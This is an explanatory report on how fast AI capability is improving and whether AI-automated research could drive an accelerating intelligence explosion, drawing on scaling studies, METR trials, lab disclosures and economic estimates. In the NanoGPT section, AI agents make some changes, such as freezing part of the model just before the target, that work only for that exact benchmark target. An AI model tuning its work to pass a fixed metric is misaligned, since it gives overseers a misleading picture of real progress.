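Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ECI rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. A doubling of compute therefore adds $6.5 \times \ln 2 \approx 4.5$ points. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute, the same slope applies to both. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the yearly gain should be

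$$6.5 \times \ln 5 + 6.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 10.5 + 7.1 = 17.6 \text{ points}.$$

The actual rise has been smaller. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. If compute only doubled each year, the predicted gain would be 4.5 + 7.1 = 11.6 points, which is less than the actual rise.

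Training compute may not have grown fivefold over this period. GPT-5 scores 12.4 points above GPT-4.5, although OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with more compute and released it about five months earlier. Much of that gain probably came from reasoning, which uses extra inference compute that the sum leaves out. The sum also fits the earlier period badly. The best score among non-reasoning models rose only 6 points a year, less than the growth of compute alone should have produced. That trend probably understates progress because it starts with GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead of its rivals in early 2023.

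The slope may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it by regressing ECI on the logarithm of compute across many models. They don't report which models they included, a margin of error, or any adjustment for release date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so without that adjustment the slope would include some of the effect of better algorithms.

Comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods and data avoids this problem. Ho and colleagues compared models this way within three families of Meta's Llama models. Converted to ECI points, the slopes range from about 2.9 to 4.8 and average 4.0, so doubling compute adds an average of 2.8 points. Epoch AI's current scores give a wider range. The largest Llama 2 model took about ten times as much compute as the smallest and scores 15.2 points higher, a slope of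 6.6. Within Llama 3.1, a fiftyfold increase in compute raised the score by 13.6 points, a slope of 3.5. A slope of 6.5 is therefore possible but near the top of the range, and the comparison covers only a dozen models from one company, none of them reasoning models.

The choice of slope changes how much of the observed progress is left for algorithms to explain. This table gives the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that would bring the total to 14 points:

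| Points per unit of log compute | If compute grows 5× a year | If compute grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 1.7× | 4.3× |
| 4.0 | 6.6× | 17× |

The same rise in scores is therefore consistent with anything from slow to extremely fast algorithmic progress. "Algorithmic" here covers everything except training compute, including better data and longer reasoning.

### Steady gains and the choice of scale

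Exponential growth in compute has produced roughly steady gains on the ECI, and the best scores have followed a nearly straight line since September 2024.

The same models appear to be improving exponentially when measured by METR's time horizon, usually defined as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with capability on their index ($R^2 = 0.85$). By their formula, each additional ECI point lengthens the time horizon by about 17 percent, and 4.5 points double it. Doubling training compute therefore doubles the time horizon if the slope is 6.5, and lengthens it by about 54 percent if the slope is 4.0.

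Neither scale is obviously the right one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the size of an ECI point comes largely from the S-shaped curve in the index's statistical model. That curve treats a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 73 to 88 percent, and nothing in the data shows that they are equal. Time horizons also lead to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. On the ECI, the two models are only 5 points apart.

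One possible explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Equal steps in difficulty would then appear as repeated doublings of the time horizon. The ranking of models is much more reliable than any claim about how far apart they are.

Acceleration is harder to establish for the same reason. METR found signs that the time horizon's doubling time shortened in 2024, from about seven months to four. Ho and colleagues' index has a similar break in April 2024, when its yearly rise went from about 8 ECI points to 16. But in simulations with no acceleration, their detection method falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

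Changes in the tests, rather than in AI, may also explain both findings. According to the essay, many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and separate models more sharply than older ones did. METR's test suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and scores start to climb faster near the point where the two sets meet. If the tests changed in similar ways, the two measures don't confirm each other.

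Even a real speed-up in 2024 would be weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because it looks like a single change of pace around the time reasoning models arrived. A loop that kept accelerating would keep shortening the time horizon's doubling time and keep increasing the yearly gain on the ECI.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this kind of pattern to argue against an intelligence explosion. He says intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement. On the ECI, with a slope of 6.5, a thousandfold increase in training compute would add 45 points, about three years of progress at the recent rate. Explosive growth in the number of chips might therefore produce a much slower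 rise in intelligence.

Equal gains on an index can still have growing value. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent, it finishes 61 percent of the time. This modest improvement in accuracy per step would turn a useless product into one that customers can use.

AI revenue has similarly grown exponentially while the best ECI score rose steadily. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was about 27 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That score rose by about 32 points between mid-2024 and mid-2026, so revenue grew by roughly 11 percent for each extra point.

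This doesn't show that training compute brings in enough revenue to fund its own acceleration. At 11 percent a point, the 4.5 points from a doubling of compute would raise revenue by about 60 percent, but the revenue loop works only if revenue more than doubles. The 60 percent estimate is probably too high, because it attributes all sales growth to better capability, when some of that growth depended on having more chips to serve customers. But customers take time to adopt better models, so some of the revenue from recent gains may not have arrived yet.

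Whether the software loop accelerates depends on how much each extra point on a capability index adds to AI research. Even if the index rises slowly, the loop can accelerate if each point speeds up research enough, since the condition for acceleration doesn't depend on the units of capability. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against people who infer an intelligence explosion directly from explosive growth in hardware.

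### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of nearly 3 times a year. The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed more to better performance than algorithms had. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a gain of about 3 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 40. The method behind the ECI gave a gain of 6 times a year.

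Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he puts the gain at about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Other central estimates have been closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 estimate with Dario Amodei's guess of 4 times a year and another study's estimate of 3 times. But when the intervals are this wide, central estimates can agree by chance.

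The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's figure of 10 also includes *post-training*, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason. By one estimate, early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks by as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have achieved. Too little information about post-training compute is public to convert such one-off gains into a yearly rate.

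The slope of capability on compute accounts for more of the spread. If the slope is shallow, added compute explains little of the improvement in capability, so better algorithms must explain most of it, and matching their effect would take much more compute. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain from algorithms of 4 times a year using the Llama 2 slope and 20 times a year using the shallower Llama 3.1 slope.

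There are also few models to compare. The simplest method is to find models that reached the same capability at different dates and measure how much less compute the later ones used. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that means efficiency improved fivefold in a month, a rate of more than 200-million-fold a year. More elaborate statistical methods avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than reported.

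Several-fold progress each year still seems more likely than not, because different methods and individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a general-knowledge test, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The evidence for any particular number is much weaker.

### Algorithms that need more compute

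All these estimates treat a better algorithm as multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models. They compared the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, with the *LSTM*, an older design that the transformer replaced after 2017.

Researchers first removed or changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as how it tracks word order or how it is adjusted during training. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects, including that of the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but combining them gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

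Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But undoing several improvements made to transformers since 2017 hardly changed how performance rose with compute, which means those improvements were worth about the same factor at every size tested.

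Extrapolated to a large training run of 2023, of about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360-fold:

$$\underbrace{352}_{\text{LSTM to transformer}} \times \underbrace{3.7}_{\text{balance of size and text}} \times \underbrace{2.6}_{\text{everything else}} \approx 3{,}360.$$

The second factor comes from Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's advice, which also matters more at larger scales. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the same improvements may yield only about a 20-fold gain. The 2024 study estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues explain all but a factor of about 6.5.

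The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose developers invented nothing new and trained transformers with about four times as much compute each year. Their algorithmic efficiency would still appear to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it wouldn't grow at all when measured against an earlier transformer. Some of the progress that earlier studies credited to a stream of inventions may come from just two of them, whose benefits grow with compute.

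The finding weakens the case for the software loop. If better algorithms help mainly at larger scales, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from each discovery than one would expect from the historical record. They might also miss good ideas, because a method that greatly improves large training runs can look unremarkable in a small trial. Compute growth would then limit both the discovery of better algorithms and the benefit from them. The revenue loop is less affected because it adds compute over time, and the largest firms gain most.

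Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023. Researchers also know much less about tuning LSTMs at scale than about tuning transformers, and better tuning could shrink the gap between them. The two changes still account for most of the gain, though, even if the measured difference in scaling exponents is off by a quarter in either direction. The study stops at 2023 and excludes reasoning and reinforcement learning, so it can't explain why models kept improving in 2025, when Ho saw little growth in training compute.

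### The case for better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better training data. Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter and mix their training text carefully, and they write or generate material for the tasks they want a model to do. Researchers who record only compute and performance can't tell whether a gain came from better text or better algorithms. Millidge does think algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, as reinforcement learning has started to work and large companies have adopted bigger changes to model design.

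Spending on data supports this view. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. *Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, shows how large the effect can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent understates the compute required, because it leaves out the training of the original model.

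In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Switching from the oldest data and recipe to the newest raised it about 15-fold, or 57 percent a year, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would give.

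Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Many design improvements are meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments on small models can't detect. Careful filtering may also help small models most, since they have little room for useless text. Most of the newer collections were selected from the same web archive, and developers can only improve a fixed stock of text so far.

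If data drives progress, the loops depend on where the data comes from. A company that pays experts to write examples needs money and people, so its growth in data comes from outside the software loop. If its models generate and check their own examples instead, it mainly needs inference compute. Patel and Han didn't study how well such synthetic data works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

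The historical record doesn't show how much each ingredient contributed, because they all grew together. Companies with the most compute also hired the most researchers, bought the best data and adopted new methods early. A statistical model can estimate each contribution only by assuming how the ingredients combine, and the Llama comparisons show how much the estimates depend on one assumed slope. Experiments that change one ingredient at a time avoid this problem, but Patel and Han's largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. Only the AI companies could afford to run the same comparison near the frontier.

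## Experiments and laboratory reports: how much AI speeds up AI research

Scaling studies measure how AI capability changes with compute. The software loop also requires each better model to speed up work on the next one. Randomised trials, of which only a few exist, measure this speedup most reliably because assigning tools at random tends to average out differences in skill and choice of task.

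### Randomised trials

The best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025, is already out of date because it used models of that time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. With AI they took 19 percent longer. They had expected to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20 percent. AI probably had less to contribute because the developers knew their own code so well.

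METR (2026) reported on a second round in February. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks in about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4 percent less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. By then, many developers disliked working without AI so much that they declined to take part or didn't submit some of their tasks. The trial therefore missed some of the work on which AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger.

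METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People using Fable 5 reached Opus 4.6's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comparison is more useful for studying the software loop than one between AI and no AI, because the loop depends on how much each new model improves on the last. But the pilot covered only one task, and participants could tell whether a change had worked by timing the script.

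### Agents working alone on NanoGPT

Other tests have AI agents work without a human partner. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, through 82 successive records. METR (2026) noted that four recent records were credited to AI agents.

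An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To estimate what human improvements cost, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model judge the effort behind each record. A 1 percent speed-up took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

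METR then had six models try to improve on a record set in March 2026. It gave each agent 32 chips and spent up to $10,000 on each five-day run. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran the claimed improvements more than 40 times, and the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 found a real speed-up of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 found about 1 percent, whereas $10,000 of human labour would have produced about 4 percent.

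These horizons depend heavily on what human progress costs, which METR could estimate only roughly:

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's set-up also wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a more efficient set-up would lower the cost but not raise the best speed-up much.

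The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two models' ideas, though these accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up. The maintainer's favourite was a change GPT-5.5 made to the way the program loads text. They described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some rejected changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, worked only for that exact target.

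Each 1 percent improvement in the human record took about the same number of hours at three minutes as at one and a half, so ideas did not obviously get harder to find, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Chips didn't hold the contestants back. The two whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This may not be true of frontier models, where testing one idea can take millions of dollars' worth of training.

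### The apple-picking model

In the *apple-picking model* proposed by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, improvements are like apples on a tree, and agents can reach only some of them. Agents pick those quickly and then run out, so one that finds a 1 percent improvement for a couple of thousand dollars may not find another if it is run again.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements. An agent finds ten of them on its first day and can't find any of the others, while a person finds one a day, of any kind. The agent is far ahead after a day, the two are level after ten days, and the person leads from then on. A second agent of the same kind would find nothing more. Earlier human work wouldn't change the comparison in the same way, because people find improvements of every kind and so use them up evenly.

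METR's agents mostly followed this pattern of quick gains and then a plateau, though the newest models still gained a little from each doubling of their budget. The agents started from a program that already contained some improvements by earlier agents, so the model implies that METR's horizons are too short for a program that only people have worked on.

If the model is right, a new AI system brings a burst of improvements that fades until a more capable system can find harder ones. The software loop then accelerates only if each burst provides much of the progress needed to build that next system. A large gain just after a release would be poor evidence of a lasting increase in speed.

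The model also helps to explain why tests of optimisation give such different results. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. NanoGPT contestants had already spent two years removing the obvious inefficiencies from their code, and the best agent improved on it by 1.5 percent.

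### Running experiments and judging ideas

Agents have also beaten researchers on a problem that looks more like science. Anthropic asked them how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The test measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

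Agents do worse when success is hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which drove the gains in coding and mathematics, works best when a computer can check the answers.

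Epoch AI's recent tests support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, even though two of them lead its capability index. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gives a preliminary answer of no, based on a new test called InnovationEval.

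### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The companies' own figures come from real frontier research, which no outside test can match, but they have no control group, and the companies choose what to publish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

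OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so the rate also depends on their choices. It will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at, even when the agents stay the same, and it will understate the agents' improvement if researchers start handing over more ambitious tasks. Longer tasks still need supervision. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

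Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. Some used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI has also disclosed that the share of its research compute going to internal coding rose a hundredfold, so the share must have started at no more than 1 percent. By August, the research organisation's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

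These figures measure input, and an agent that runs for eight hours may achieve little. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

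Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it is a count of lines without accounting for their quality.

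An eightfold rise in code output does not by itself show how much research has sped up. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning and checking, and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they would have only twice as much time for the other work, so they could at most double their code output. An eightfold rise means that coding depends less on other work than this example assumes, or that much of the new code has little value.

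Kwa, a METR researcher, takes the first view and argues that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. One objection is that when code is easy to produce, a team can try many more ideas but still finds good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and the later Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

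This test favors the models because it includes only moments when the researcher took a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, models won only about 20 percent of the time. If one moment in ten were a wrong turn, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher at about 24 percent of all moments. The improvement from one model to the other is more informative than either score.

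### Surveys of researchers

Surveys give the largest estimates, but they are the weakest evidence. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, median estimates of the gain from AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

The 2025 trial suggests how far off such answers can be. Developers believed they had saved 20 percent of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but their actual speed was 0.84 times normal. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to 2.7-fold and METR's range to 0.9 to 1.3. The error may well differ with newer tools, but the trial shows that the lower end of METR's range is compatible with no gain.

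Anthropic accepts that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. Small samples can also make a dramatic finding look firmer than it is. In another Anthropic poll, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

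People may also answer based only on the tasks where they use AI most. These errors matter because Cunningham and colleagues rely on reported gains to estimate how strong the software loop is.

### Faster tasks and faster progress

All these measurements concern the work that goes into AI research, but the loop depends on how much progress that work produces. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

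Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Some of the acceleration might also be Anthropic catching up with other companies, since the best public scores on Epoch AI's index have followed a nearly straight line since September 2024.

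METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI alone has raised the pace of progress about 1.7-fold on the main estimate, or 1.3-fold on the estimate that includes other companies. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

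Anthropic's safety rules treat a doubling of the earlier pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI is the plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

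Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. At the growth rates from earlier sections, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing 225-fold a year. If training compute still grew fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 45-fold, which is about three and a half times its old pace on the same scale. Under Cotra's own assumptions, it would need roughly two to three times its old pace.

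Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra estimates that it took four to nine times as much at first and takes perhaps ten times as much by now, because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the latest internal models.

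The match is less impressive than it looks because self-reports have been too high before and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour counted for 70 percent of discovery and experiments for 30, tripling the pace would take about five times the labour instead of nine. A 45-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is also near the top of Ho's range of 2 to 50. Anthropic's algorithms may be improving extraordinarily fast, or its index may overstate the acceleration.

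Cotra's argument explains how a company can report enormous gains on individual tasks but only modest ones in its models. Some of the gain is lost to waiting for experiments, and some to work that has become the new bottleneck. At Anthropic, agents produce so much code that reviewing it now holds up the engineers. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and METR found in its tests that models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

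The effect of a fixed speed-up also fades as improvements get harder to find. To keep progress at double the old rate, research labour must keep growing faster than it used to, so Anthropic's models must become steadily more useful to its researchers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the next year. But its estimate covers a period in which Anthropic's training compute was also growing, so it can't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

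## Statistical estimates of how strong the loops are

Whether faster research can sustain itself depends on elasticities that nobody has measured directly. Economists estimate them from historical data, mostly by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort on it grew.

### The return to research

The *return to research*, Jones's ratio $\lambda/\beta$, is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. A fully automated software loop accelerates only if this return is above 1.

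When efficiency improves at a steady rate, the return is a ratio of two growth rates:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R},$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows 10 percent a year and efficiency grows 20 percent, the return is 2. The rate has to be steady because only then do the additional researchers exactly make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

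*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on this. It found that doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research was becoming less productive in every area it examined. Chip density still grew by about 35 percent a year, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), while The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in research productivity at 6.8 percent a year. Research effort must therefore have grown by roughly 6.8 percent a year to keep progress steady. The return, meaning growth in chip density divided by growth in research effort, is then about 35 / 6.8, or 5. This is less discouraging for the loops than the fall in productivity suggests, because the return can be well above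 1 even as ideas get harder to find.

For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives a return of only 0.27, because productivity grew 1.41 percent a year and research effort grew 5.15 percent. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed these data and got a similar figure, 0.25, but couldn't rule out that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity. Both series rise so smoothly that 66 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$. The economy-wide figure is also weak evidence about AI, since a 1 percent rise in national productivity doesn't create 1 percent more researchers.

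### Returns in software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| The chess program Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |

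(The chess interval is a rough one, calculated from the standard error.)

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the first four rows each rest on a single average rate of improvement. One observation can't determine two exponents, so those four estimates depend partly on assumptions. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in the field.

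Chess has much better data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, so the simple ratio gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio is misleading here because progress was not in a steady state, and using it amounts to assuming that the early, easy gains would continue. With the fitted exponents of 0.39 for effort and 0.48 for difficulty, the growth rate would instead fall by about 17 percent a year (0.39 × 23 − 0.48 × 55 ≈ −17).

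Even the chess estimate may not be causal. Developers may put more work into a project when it looks promising, so progress may attract effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the paper-counting method to language models and found a higher return than in vision or reinforcement learning. Their central estimates for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90 percent interval for language models lies just above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns were this high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

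That calculation uses an average $\lambda$ of 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of discovery. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, though they hope the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is more reliable than either exponent. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 while keeping the ratio fixed lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

Counting papers can also bias the ratio. For example, "residual connections", which make deep networks easier to train, came to language models from computer vision, so vision research contributed to progress that the method attributes to language researchers. If effort outside the field grew more slowly than effort inside it, the true return is higher than the estimate.

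Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, adjusts the estimates by Erdil and colleagues. Most of those estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. Including them might raise the return by up to a factor of 2, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of 2, so Eth and Davidson's best guess is about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power every year. These adjustments are judgements, and whether the loop accelerates depends on the last one.

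### Whether AI researchers can do without more chips

If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the effect on AI progress depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of either limits output.

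Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of four laboratories. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, and make 27 yearly observations. If a laboratory minimises its costs, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant},$$

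where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation and found $\sigma = 2.58$, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

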